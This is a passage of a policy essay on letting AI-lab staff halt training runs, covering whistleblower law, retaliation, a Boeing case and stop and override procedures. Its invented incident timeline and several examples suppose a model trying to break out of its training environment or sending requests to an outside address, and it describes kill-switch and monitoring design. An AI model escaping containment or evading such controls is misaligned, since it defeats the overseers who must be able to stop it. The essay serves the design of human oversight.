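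Employees should have to name a hazard but not prove it. Otherwise, those who already think they need solid data before speaking up will stay silent. An unexplained observation should be enough, and so should a gap in the safeguards, such as a run that no monitor covers, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Some complaints will be borderline. "Our tests could not detect a deceptive model" is true of many models, but it becomes specific if the company is about to rely on those tests to give this model wider access. The reviewer should accept doubtful cases for the first hour, since an hour's delay does little harm.

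### Another route for general objections

Critics can reply that this condition favours the company, because it lets employees correct details but leaves the direction to executives. Staff can stop work over a wrongly configured server but not because the whole project might be reckless, which would be a far more important reason. Dangers that build up slowly across many runs may also never produce an observation that justifies halting any one of them.

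General objections do need an answer, but halting a run for an hour is a poor way to get one. The engineer on duty would be deciding for the whole company, and the run would then resume with nothing settled. General objections should go to the people who can change the company's plans, and those people should have to respond.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model for handling technical dissent. An employee there can submit a differing professional opinion to a panel of three, ideally people with technical expertise from outside the employee's chain of command, and can appeal the panel's decision. This process would work for a claim such as "our safeguards will not be adequate for the next model", which experts can examine over several weeks. It would work less well for "the industry is moving too fast", which is partly a judgement about how much risk is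 acceptable and depends partly on what competitors do.

A company could put such questions to its board, along with the results of an anonymous staff vote. Bostrom and colleagues found that a majority vote performed well in their model because a few extreme opinions cannot decide the outcome. A vote would also be more informative than a list of signatures, since people who don't sign a letter may disagree with it, be cautious or lack time. The vote would not bind the board, and employees with valuable shares may vote to protect them, but the directors would at least know whether a view came from 3% or 60% of the staff.

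Employees have already begun to organise without such a procedure. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. According to The Irish Times, she encouraged those who stay in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Letters, meetings and collective bargaining are suitable ways to use that leverage. If staff used safety stops for the same purpose, managers would begin to treat every stop as a protest, even when an employee had a genuine safety concern.

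Employees are more likely to misuse stop authority deliberately if the company offers no serious route for general objections. Large training runs nearly always produce some strange log lines, and employees who believe the project is reckless and get no answer from executives will be tempted to report one as a specific hazard.

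## Protecting the person who stops the work

In most of the United States, an AI developer could legally fire an engineer for halting a training run, even if the engineer acted honestly, because employers may generally dismiss staff for any reason that no law or contract forbids. The closest legal protections cover people who refuse a dangerous task assigned to them, or who report a danger to someone with the power to deal with it.

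The night-shift engineer could refuse to launch the next job or report the strange requests to the security team. Pausing the run is a different kind of act because it interrupts other people's work. Suppose the engineer pauses it in good faith, and an hour later a colleague traces the requests to a badly configured server. A useful test of any law is whether it would protect the engineer in this case, since most false stops will look much like this one.

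### The right to refuse dangerous work

The leading American case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), began at a Whirlpool factory where a wire-mesh screen caught objects that fell from an overhead conveyor. Maintenance workers had to go out onto the screen, and in June 1974 one of them fell through it and died. Less than two weeks later, two of his colleagues refused a foreman's order to work on the screen. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and put written reprimands in their files, according to the official summary of the decision.

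The case turned on a federal regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2). In a passage that Justia reproduces, the regulation lets employers ordinarily discipline someone who refuses normal duties because of an alleged hazard. It makes an exception for refusals that meet five conditions, which Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, set out for investigators at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA):

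1. The employee reasonably fears death or serious injury.
2. The employee refuses in good faith.
3. There is no reasonable alternative, such as a safer way of doing the same task.
4. There is too little time to have the authorities deal with the danger.
5. Where possible, the employee has asked the employer to correct the danger, and the employer has not done so.

The Supreme Court upheld the regulation unanimously. A worker who meets the conditions keeps the protection even if the danger turns out not to be real, because the test is what a reasonable person would have concluded at the time. But Justice Potter Stewart warned that workers who refuse take a risk, because the employer may punish them if a court later finds that they acted unreasonably.

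Even a justified refusal achieves little beyond keeping the worker out of danger. The employer does not have to pay for the time, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981). Workers cannot order the employer to fix the hazard or, Stewart added, clear other people out of the workplace. Congress considered letting the Labor Department temporarily shut down dangerous plants but decided against it. Perez notes that a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the site, and that the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. Since Congress did not give inspectors that power, it is not surprising that maintenance workers lack it too.

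The five conditions don't fit a dangerous model well, because they concern danger to the person refusing, and the danger from a model is mostly to strangers. The fourth condition also assumes that an inspector could come if there were time, but OSHA does not inspect training runs.

Even OSHA's trained investigators found the rule hard to apply, and an engineer deciding what to do at three in the morning would have to rely on the same test. In the 2014 financial year, about 22% of the cases that reached OSHA's internal review bodies involved a possible misapplication of the rule. In one of Garrahan's examples, an employer fired a labourer about ten minutes after he refused to drive a forklift that he said nobody had trained him to use. OSHA dismissed his complaint because he had not contacted the agency first, without considering whether ten minutes gave him enough time to do so.

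### Refusals that protect other people

Some American transport workers have a broader right. OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* explains that seamen may refuse duties, and truck drivers may refuse to drive a vehicle, if they reasonably fear that doing so would seriously injure members of the public. Both must first ask the employer to correct the problem.

Railway workers may also refuse to authorise the use of track or equipment in an imminently hazardous condition. They must act in good faith, reasonably believe that someone could die or be seriously injured, and have no reasonable alternative. In effect, the law protects a worker who withholds approval at a hold point, even when this stops other people's work. For example, an inspector who will not approve a damaged stretch of track holds up every train due to run over it.

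A similar law for AI could protect an engineer who withholds a required approval before a training run or a release, but it would be of little use once the run had started.

### California's refinery rule

California goes further for oil refineries. A 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery endangered 19 workers, and about 15,000 residents sought medical attention, according to the United Steelworkers in the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *Refinery and chemical plants* (2026). In 2017 the state adopted a safety standard requiring refineries to have stop-work procedures.

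Under the text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, any refinery employee may refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious physical harm. Any employee may also recommend that the qualified operator in charge of a unit shut down all or part of a process because of a safety hazard. The operator may order a shutdown with or without such a recommendation. Contractors' staff may refuse tasks and recommend shutdowns on the same terms as the refinery's own employees.

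This arrangement would suit an AI developer quite well. The engineer on duty could serve as the operator in charge, and a researcher on another team who noticed something odd could recommend a halt. Refineries must record each recommendation as well as each shutdown. If an AI developer did the same, it would have a list of recommended halts that didn't happen, and it should look there first for missed stops.

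It is less clear whether the rule would protect an operator who shut down a unit by mistake. The stop-work provision gives the operator authority to act on "a process safety hazard" and does not mention mistakes or retaliation. An operator misled by a faulty gauge might have to rely on more general laws. But a refinery would find it awkward to discipline someone for using a power that the state requires it to grant, so the operator is in a better position than the night-shift engineer.

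The refinery rule's future is uncertain. The industry's trade association sued in 2019, and in a 2024 settlement the state agreed to propose amendments. The amendments concern definitions, hazard analysis and employee participation in safety reviews. The Senate committee does not list the shutdown powers among them. SB 966, a bill to write the existing rights into statute, stalled in August 2026 when an Assembly member had it moved to the inactive file, according to CalMatters' *SB 966* (2026).

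### What California's AI law protects

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text on FindLaw, such a company may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for disclosing certain information to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

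The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken California's frontier AI law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a particular kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control.

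Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that this definition could cover anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. Other employees may still report violations of the law. Contractors generally have no protection, even though developers often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to the bill.

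If the night-shift engineer only messaged the security team, SB 53 might protect the engineer even though the warning was wrong, because the law requires only reasonable cause. But a strange line in a log probably doesn't give anyone reasonable cause to expect more than 50 deaths. For a government AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The engineer could meet that standard far more easily.

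SB 53 does not protect the halt itself, because pausing the run is not a disclosure. If the engineer paused the run, sent the message and was then dismissed, the engineer would first have to show in court that the message contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway for legitimate reasons. That standard is demanding, but an unauthorised halt that wasted $200,000 is the sort of reason a company would offer.

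That defence would be much weaker if the company's own rules had allowed the engineer to pause the run. A written right to halt would therefore give staff some legal protection that SB 53 alone does not. A large developer could strengthen that protection by including the right, and a ban on retaliation, in the safety framework that California requires it to publish. Punishing someone for an honest stop would then arguably violate the framework and therefore state law, and any employee could report the violation.

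SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. Anyone who makes a report receives monthly updates, and officers and directors see the reports and responses at least every quarter. Employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. As the Institute for Law & AI notes, an employee could use the channel properly, have their name leak, and then have no claim under the ban if the company punishes them.

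The maximum fine for violating the whistleblower protections is $10,000, which is negligible for a company with over $500 million in revenue. A private lawsuit could cost the company more, though commentators disagree about how much. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages, while the Institute for Law & AI expects a successful employee to receive damages. Employees can also ask a judge for an order before the case ends, and the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten their colleagues. For someone whose shares are about to vest, an early order could be worth more than damages awarded three years later.

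### New York, Congress and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers developers above the same computing threshold. It requires them to publish a transparency report for each frontier model and places further duties on those with revenue of $500 million or more, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators removed the original bill's whistleblower protections. The act would therefore not protect an engineer who halted a run.

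New York's general whistleblower law is more helpful. It covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no threshold of 50 deaths. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in the dangerous activity. The engineer could argue that pausing the run was a refusal to take part, but a court might well answer that the engineer could have stopped working on the run without pausing it.

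A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill was still pending in November. It would protect people for reporting a problem, but not for halting work. A mistaken report could qualify if the person reasonably believed it described a security vulnerability, a violation of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public.

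The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. The Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to investigate AI companies. The bill has supporters in both parties, so somebody will probably introduce it again.

The European Union extended its 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of AI Act violations, with effect from August 2026. The directive protects employees, contractors, and relatives who might suffer because of a report. The Institute for Law & AI criticises SB 53 for leaving relatives out, and points out that this could matter in San Francisco, where couples often both work in AI. The directive protects people whose reports turn out to be wrong, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was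 true. But ordinary law still governs acts that were not necessary to reveal the violation. The engineer could have revealed everything in a message, so the directive would probably not protect the halt.

An older European rule, the 1989 directive on safety at work, comes much closer to protecting the person who stops the work. If there is serious and imminent danger to workers or other people and the immediate superior cannot be reached, employers must make sure that workers can take appropriate steps to avoid the danger. Employers may not penalise workers for doing so unless the workers were careless or negligent.

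Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 has a similar provision and says explicitly that a reasonable belief in the danger is enough. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a case about a chef who refused to cook chicken he considered unfit to eat, an appeal tribunal held that the "other persons" at risk could include the public. An engineer in London who halted a run and turned out to be wrong would therefore have a reasonable chance of protection, though a tribunal would still have to accept that the traffic looked like a serious and imminent danger and that pausing the run was an appropriate response. American legislators who want to protect people who stop work could start from this wording, since it covers what a person does about a danger as well as what they say about it.

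### How often employers retaliate anyway

Legal bans do not reliably prevent retaliation. A whistleblower protection law has covered most US federal civil servants since 1989. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears their employment appeals, surveyed them in 1992 and 2010. In both surveys, about a third of those who believed they had been identified as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or threats.

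The figures are worse in major corporate scandals. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person claimed to have been fired, forced out or given significantly different duties. These were unusually damaging allegations against whole companies, so an engineer who pauses a run for an hour should face much less hostility.

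Survey estimates of retaliation in ordinary workplaces vary so widely that they are hard to use. In surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, the share of employees who said they faced retaliation after reporting misconduct rose from 22% in 2013 to 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. Retaliation is unlikely to have almost quadrupled in seven years, so some of the rise probably reflects who answered and what they counted as retaliation. The figures also rely on employees' own accounts, and some may have counted a poor performance review that they deserved.

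None of these sources measures what happens after someone stops work. A halt disrupts colleagues more than a confidential report does and is more visible to them, which could make retaliation more likely. But a halt that the company has authorised and that ends within the hour could reduce that risk, because it involves no accusation of wrongdoing. An AI developer would have to collect its own data to find out which effect is stronger.

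### OpenAI's disputes with its own staff

The best-known disputes at an AI developer have been about speaking out. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left the company and refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law had given Kokotajlo little protection.

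Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He called the provision a mistake and said he had not known about it but should have. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements. A threat like this works even if, as Altman said, the company never carried it out, because people who sign to keep their shares stay quiet.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on one of its safety teams, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had received a formal warning for sharing a memo with board members, in which he argued that the company's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He said the alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company told him that the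 memo was a major reason it fired him instead of giving him another warning. OpenAI said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his later claims.

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the accusation. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, almost nobody can prove that the dismissal was retaliation. OpenAI would find it just as hard to prove that it was not.

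Outsiders cannot settle the dispute over either of these dismissals, because both disputes depend on what managers were thinking. A stop would leave better evidence than a memo or an argument in a meeting. The log would record when the engineer halted the run and what they had seen, and the reviewer would put the finding in writing before anyone had a reason to change their account. If the company dismissed the engineer four months later, both sides would at least agree on the facts of the stop.

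OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in October 2024, prohibits retaliation against employees who make protected reports and provides a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. In its scaling policy of the same month, Anthropic promised to let staff report violations of the policy anonymously, to protect them from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. These commitments improve on the exit agreements of early 2024, but they protect people who report a problem, so engineers still do not know what will happen to them if they stop work and turn out to be wrong.

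### Separating mistakes from misconduct

A company can fill this gap without waiting for a legislature. It could promise that nobody will lose pay, position or shares for a stop made in good faith, even if it was wrong. The promise should not require the engineer's belief to have been reasonable, although most of the laws do. The people who judge the stop will already know that the server was badly configured, so the clue will look more obvious to them than it did to the engineer at three in the morning. If an engineer's honest stops are often unreasonable, the company can offer more training or move them, at the same pay, to work that does not involve monitoring runs.

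Aviation and medicine have a more detailed approach called just culture, which tries to avoid both blaming people for every error and excusing everything. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped develop it, proposed consoling people for human error, coaching them for risky habits and punishing them only for recklessness. A developer could apply the same distinctions to false stops.

| What the engineer did | How to regard it | What the company should do |
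|---|---|---|
| Misread a confusing log | Honest error | Thank the engineer and fix the log |
| Skipped a ten-second check of the server status page, as the whole team usually does | Risky habit | Coach the team and put the status next to the log |
| Halted a critical service by a method they knew could destroy customers' data, when a safe one was available | Recklessness | Consider discipline |
| Invented a hazard to free up the run's chips | Deliberate misuse | Discipline the engineer |

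James Reason, a psychologist who studied industrial accidents, suggested asking whether a similarly trained colleague might have done the same thing in the same circumstances. A reviewer at an AI developer could show the log to three engineers who do not know the outcome and ask each what they would do. If even one would have paused the run, it is hard to call the stop reckless.

The same protection should cover an engineer who sees the log, honestly judges it harmless and lets a dangerous run continue. If the company punished staff for missed stops but not for false ones, they would protect themselves by halting runs over almost anything. The company would also learn less from its accidents, because people who expect punishment hide what they saw.

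Sidney Dekker, who writes about safety and accident investigation, objects that someone has to decide where the line between an error and a reckless act falls, and he thinks who decides matters more than where they put it. A manager who has just missed a deadline may sincerely judge an act reckless when a colleague from another team would attribute it to the engineer's tiredness and a bad log.

### Who decides, and who knows the engineer's name

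The manager whose run was halted should not decide whether the engineer stopped it in good faith, and neither should anyone whose bonus depends on that run. Someone outside the engineer's chain of command should make that decision and report to the board's safety committee. Under SB 53, when an employee accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to include that person when it shares the report with the other officers and directors. A developer could likewise keep a manager from seeing the file on a stop if the engineer criticises that manager's decisions.

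Anonymity offers limited protection to someone who halts a run. The company has to record which account paused it, partly to catch an intruder using a stolen password, and if only one engineer was on duty, everyone will know who it was anyway. Similarly, employees at California's refineries may report hazards anonymously and must receive a written answer within 30 days, but the refinery has to document every shutdown, and the operator in charge is easy to identify.

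Hastings-Woodhouse suggests offering dissenters a surrogate who represents them so that they can remain anonymous. This would suit a researcher who wants to recommend a halt and can wait until morning. A surrogate could also help the night-shift engineer afterwards by speaking for them at the review, so that they do not have to argue with their own lead in front of colleagues.

Confidentiality can also fail. In July 2026, Senator Grassley asked Meta about an allegation that it had dismissed two anonymous whistleblowers after they cooperated with a Senate committee. According to his office's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026), the letter making the allegation said both had consistently received exemplary evaluations. Grassley invited Meta to say if it disagreed. Whether or not the allegation is true, a developer should assume that the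 name of anyone who stops work will get out, and make sure the person is safe when it does.

### Checking pay and promotion later

Few managers would fire an engineer immediately for stopping the work, but they could more easily give the engineer a slightly smaller bonus months later or leave them off the next interesting project. To detect this, someone outside the team could compare the engineer's pay, ratings and assignments with those of similar colleagues six months, one year and two years after the stop, and ask the manager to explain any unfavourable difference.

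The company could also look for a pattern across everyone who called a stop, though small numbers limit what it could detect. Suppose 12 people called one last year. If nobody held it against them, each would have about an even chance of getting a pay rise below the median for their colleagues. Eight or more of the 12 would then fall below the median by luck about 19% of the time, and ten or more about 2% of the time. The comparison could reveal widespread retaliation but would miss a manager who punished one person, so the company needs the individual checks as well.

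Dismissals need a stricter rule because dismissed employees lose their unvested shares. A developer could require the board's safety committee to approve the dismissal of anyone who had called a stop in the past year. If the company dismissed that person, the shares due to vest over the following 12 months would still vest unless the committee found serious misconduct. The researcher with $2 million in shares would no longer risk losing half of them by halting a run.

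Such a generous promise would tempt employees who expect to lose their jobs to call a stop before they are dismissed. The company could exclude anyone whose dismissal it had begun in writing before the stop, and could check the order in its logs. A few people might still time a stop well enough to benefit. That would cost the company some shares, but the loss is small if it means other engineers no longer worry about losing theirs.

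## A stop procedure for an AI developer, from first halt to restart

An employee can give a warning without being penalized and still achieve nothing. In the summer of 2018, Edward Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, asked the company to stop the production line. He kept his job, but Boeing did not stop the line. Pierson described these events to Congress in *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (2019).

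### A request to stop the 737 line

Boeing was raising output from 47 to 52 aircraft a month although parts were arriving late. Ed Pierson told the committee that overdue jobs had risen to more than ten times the normal number and that quality problems had increased by over 30%. On 9 June he emailed the head of the 737 programme, skipping several levels of management, and recommended shutting down the line so that staff could regroup and finish the aircraft safely. The executive replied that safety came before the schedule but did not address the proposed shutdown. When they met on 18 July, he told Pierson, "We can't do that. I can't do that."

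Pierson retired two weeks later, as he had planned. In October a 737 MAX crashed, killing 189 people. He wrote to the chief executive in December and to the board on 19 February 2019, more than eight months after his first email. A second 737 MAX crashed on 10 March, killing 157.

Boeing called any link between factory conditions and the crashes "completely unfounded", according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 whistleblower*. Investigators focused on the design of the flight-control software, which had reacted to wrong sensor readings. There is no proof that stopping the line would have prevented either crash, so the case is better evidence of what can happen to a stop request than of what caused the accidents.

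A senior manager and former Navy squadron commander would have had a better chance of getting an answer than most employees. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2019) cited an internal Boeing survey from November 2016 in which 39% of respondents reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The right to stop the line for an hour would not have helped Pierson much, because an exhausted workforce with a large backlog needs a longer halt. He needed someone who did not run the line to review his request by a fixed deadline, and a way to reach the board in less than eight months. The executive's "I can't do that" suggests the head of the programme did not feel free to stop it. A company needs to know in advance who can approve a long halt.

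### From a junior employee to the board

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a procedure in which a serious warning would reach the board within hours. She designed it for a hypothetical project run by the US government, with a board of technical experts that draws its powers from Congress. A company could copy the steps, but its board would probably have less expertise and a greater stake in the launch date.

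1. A member of the technical staff suspects an extreme and imminent danger, such as a model trying to break out of its training environment, and asks for a halt.
2. A designated contact carries out the halt. Senior staff take turns in this role, and the employee needs nobody else's agreement.
3. The employee justifies the halt in a report to the internal compliance and risk monitoring teams, perhaps within the hour.
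4. If the threat seems credible, the employee's report goes to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. The longer the halt lasts, the more senior the person who must approve it.
5. If nobody has resolved the concern by then, the board decides whether to extend the halt or resume the run.

Leaders could also order a halt, because they may be the first to learn of some dangers. The President could halt a run through the same contact after learning of a diplomatic crisis. A company's chief executive could order a halt after hearing from the government that spies are stealing the model's weights.

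Before a run resumes, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the board should need a supermajority for its most consequential decisions, such as resuming training after a pause. Restarting a run that one junior employee had stopped would then require a supermajority of the board.

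That would be excessive for a badly configured server. She expects lower levels to settle such cases but doesn't say which ones they may settle. A company could make the approval needed to restart depend on what the reviewer finds. If the reviewer traces the signal to an ordinary fault, the reviewer's signature is enough. If the model got out, or nobody can explain the signal, the decision goes to the board's safety committee.

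The safety case is a harder problem. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody may be able to make a complete one for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that long pauses are likely. A government project with no domestic rivals might tolerate such pauses, but a company probably would not, and its executives would be tempted to treat the safety case as a formality.

A narrower restart case would be more realistic. The team would show that it understands what caused this halt, has removed the cause, and has looked for the same weakness in other runs. Whether the model is safe enough to develop further is a question for the hold points. Showing that the bad behaviour has disappeared should not be enough, since Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a hasty patch can reinforce it.

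OpenAI has since built a central system that could do the designated contact's job without anyone having to answer the phone. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, every research job has an identifier, and the engine running the model checks that the job still has permission before producing any output. A researcher or an automated monitor can have the job terminated. The engine then refuses the job's requests, even if the program around the model keeps sending them.

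If Control Room itself breaks down, the engines reject all requests until it recovers. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that this already applied to frontier research and would soon apply to the rest.

With such a system, the senior person on duty can spend the hour reviewing the halt instead of carrying it out. Staff also need to know that they are allowed to use the system. CIOL leaves open whether a researcher may stop another team's job, and OpenAI's published safety frameworks do not give employees that right. An engineer who has access to the controls but no written permission might still wait for a manager.

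### A supervisor whom the company cannot dismiss

A procedure that ends with the company's own board may not restrain a chief executive who has the board's support. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want an independent supervisor inside each frontier developer, who would hold the power to order a stop and would not report to the chief executive. The supervisor's team would have the same access as employees and be paid from a fund that all the developers contribute to.

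The supervisor could stop a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment.

A concern would follow roughly the route that Pierson lacked, going first to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, and finally to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step.

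The list mostly covers decisions to begin something, so it may not help with a run that goes wrong overnight. For emergencies, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short stop that only the outside body could extend, with a fast right of appeal. They leave the details to a later contract between the developers and that body. An engineer's initial halt would cover overnight failures, and the outside body could stop a launch that the executives and the board both want.

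The outside body does not exist yet, and a developer that accepted these stops alone would fall behind its rivals. Under the proposal, the stops would therefore take effect only after a set number of developers had signed. Until then, each company could publish a map showing who holds each power to stop, who can override it, and which body must be told of an override. The map would cost little and reveal nothing about the models. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may have an interest in more decisions being recorded, but a company could draw up the map without buying anything.

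An independent supervisor may still fail to act. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the supervisor to record decisions not to intervene, and someone else to review them.

### Three ways to allocate the power

A company could let all its technical staff call the initial halt, or only named staff, such as the engineer in charge of each shift. It could also adopt Hastings-Woodhouse's alternative, in which staff can only request a halt and a compliance or risk team must review the request promptly.

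| | All technical staff | Named holders | Request only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds after someone decides | Minutes, if a holder is awake | As long as the review takes |
| Expertise | Uneven | High, if the company chooses and trains them well | High, if the reviewers know the system |
| Access to information | Whoever sees the evidence can act on it | Holders depend on others to tell them | Reviewers can combine reports from several teams |
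| Exposure to misuse | Many people and accounts that could cause a false stop | Fewer false stops, but few people to deceive or pressure into keeping quiet | Few false stops, but reviewers can bury a request |
| Fit with the chief executive's responsibility | Weakest, since the chief executive answers for halts by people they may never have met | Good, since the chief executive can choose the holders | Closest, since managers keep the decision |

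The best argument for giving all technical staff stop authority is that nobody can predict who will see the first sign of danger or how long the company will have to react. If a model is already sending data out, the company may lose its chance to stop it in the minutes spent finding an authorised person. This option produces the most false stops, but the loss from pausing a training run for an hour is small enough to tolerate.

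An engineer who is the named holder of stop authority for a shift cannot assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem. A company can also train twenty people far more thoroughly than a thousand. Thorough training matters most when stopping could hurt someone, for example by cutting off a model that a hospital relies on.

Requests for review suit worries that are vague or slow to develop. A researcher who would not dare to halt a colleague's run may be willing to ask a question about it, so the company might hear more warnings. The reviewer can also see evidence that the researcher cannot. But if a model could do serious damage within minutes, even a good review may come too late.

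How well requests work depends largely on what happens if nobody answers. A request is nearly as strong as an initial halt if the run pauses automatically unless the reviewer rejects the request within, say, 15 minutes. If the work continues when nobody answers, the employee is in the same position as Pierson.

A company can allocate stop authority differently for different systems. All technical staff could be allowed to halt training runs and internal agents, since this does little harm. For services that customers depend on, named staff could hold the authority, and any employee could ask them to use it. In each case, one named person on every shift should have the job of responding.

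### Does divided command slow a company in a crisis?

Critics of stop authority can point out that a company needs one person giving orders in an emergency. Suppose attackers are stealing a model's weights, and the security team is using AI agents to trace them. An engineer who doesn't know about the attack sees the agents searching servers and halts them, which gives the attackers another hour.

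A company should list in advance the few systems that only the person leading the emergency response may stop. The list should be short, and someone outside the teams that run those systems should approve it. Otherwise, every team will describe its own work as essential.

An initial halt leaves most of the command structure unchanged. The engineer may stop the run but may not choose the repair, redirect other staff or restart the run. As soon as the reviewer finds a real hazard, one named incident lead takes charge, and further orders go through that person. The chief executive still answers for the outcome, much as they would if a junior employee set off the fire alarm.

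Waiting for orders can also slow a company's response. If the engineer has to find an executive who understands the problem, the run continues while they talk. An initial halt gives executives time to think before the situation gets worse.

### Does an override make the power empty?

An executive can restart the run, so an employee's stop does not settle what the company will do after the first hour. But someone must then decide whether to restart and take responsibility for that decision. At Boeing, by contrast, the executive who would not stop the line never had to sign a statement explaining why.

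The rules for an override should make it hard to use casually:

- During the first hour, only the reviewer may end the halt early, after looking at the evidence. Nobody may order the engineer to withdraw it.
- After that, an executive who wants to override writes down the reason before the work resumes and answers the specific hazard that the engineer named.
- The board's safety committee gets a copy the same day, and so does the engineer.
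- An irreversible step, such as publishing the weights, needs a second signature from someone who does not report to that executive.

A confident executive can meet these conditions in ten minutes, but one who only wants to keep to the schedule may hesitate to put that in writing. The engineer can also see whether the answer deals with the hazard, and can appeal to the committee if it does not.

These rules do not stop a chief executive and a compliant board from continuing with dangerous work. The strongest reason to add an outside supervisor is that it could stop them. Inside the company, the override keeps a single employee from blocking work indefinitely over a disagreement about risk.

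### From 02:10 to the restart

In the following invented example, the night-shift engineer works at a company that has adopted these rules and has a shutdown system as fast as OpenAI's.

| Time | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Engineer on duty | Notices requests from a closed training environment to an unknown address |
| 02:13 | Engineer | Finds no fault on the server status page and halts the run, giving a one-line reason |
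| 02:14 | Shutdown system | Has cut off the model's output, and pages the reviewer, the training lead and the security team |
| 02:20 | Security analyst | Blocks the address, saves the evidence and searches other runs for the same traffic |
| 02:31 | Security analyst | Finds a second run contacting the address and halts it too |
| 03:05 | Engineer and reviewer | The engineer files a half-page report, and the reviewer signs a finding that the model's own code made the requests |
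| 03:13 | Executive on call | Signs an extended halt until noon and names an incident lead |
| 08:00 | Incident lead | Briefs the board's safety committee |
| 11:30 | Training and security teams | Discover that a server supplying software to the environment was passing requests to the internet |
| 12:00 | Head of safety | Signs a further extension until the next evening |
| 16:00 | Security team | Closes the route for every run, then tries to get out through it |
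| 10:00 next day | Training lead | Submits the restart case |
| 14:00 next day | Reviewer, head of security and safety committee | Sign the restart |

On most nights the procedure would be much shorter. If at 02:40 the reviewer traced the requests to a misconfigured server, they could sign that finding and the run could resume at 02:45. Since the last checkpoint was saved at 01:40, the company would have lost a little over an hour.

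If the reviewer does not answer within ten minutes, the system should page a second one. If nobody has signed anything by 03:13, the run should stay halted. O'Brien and colleagues similarly advise developers to decide in advance who takes over when the top decision-makers are unavailable.

#### What to save

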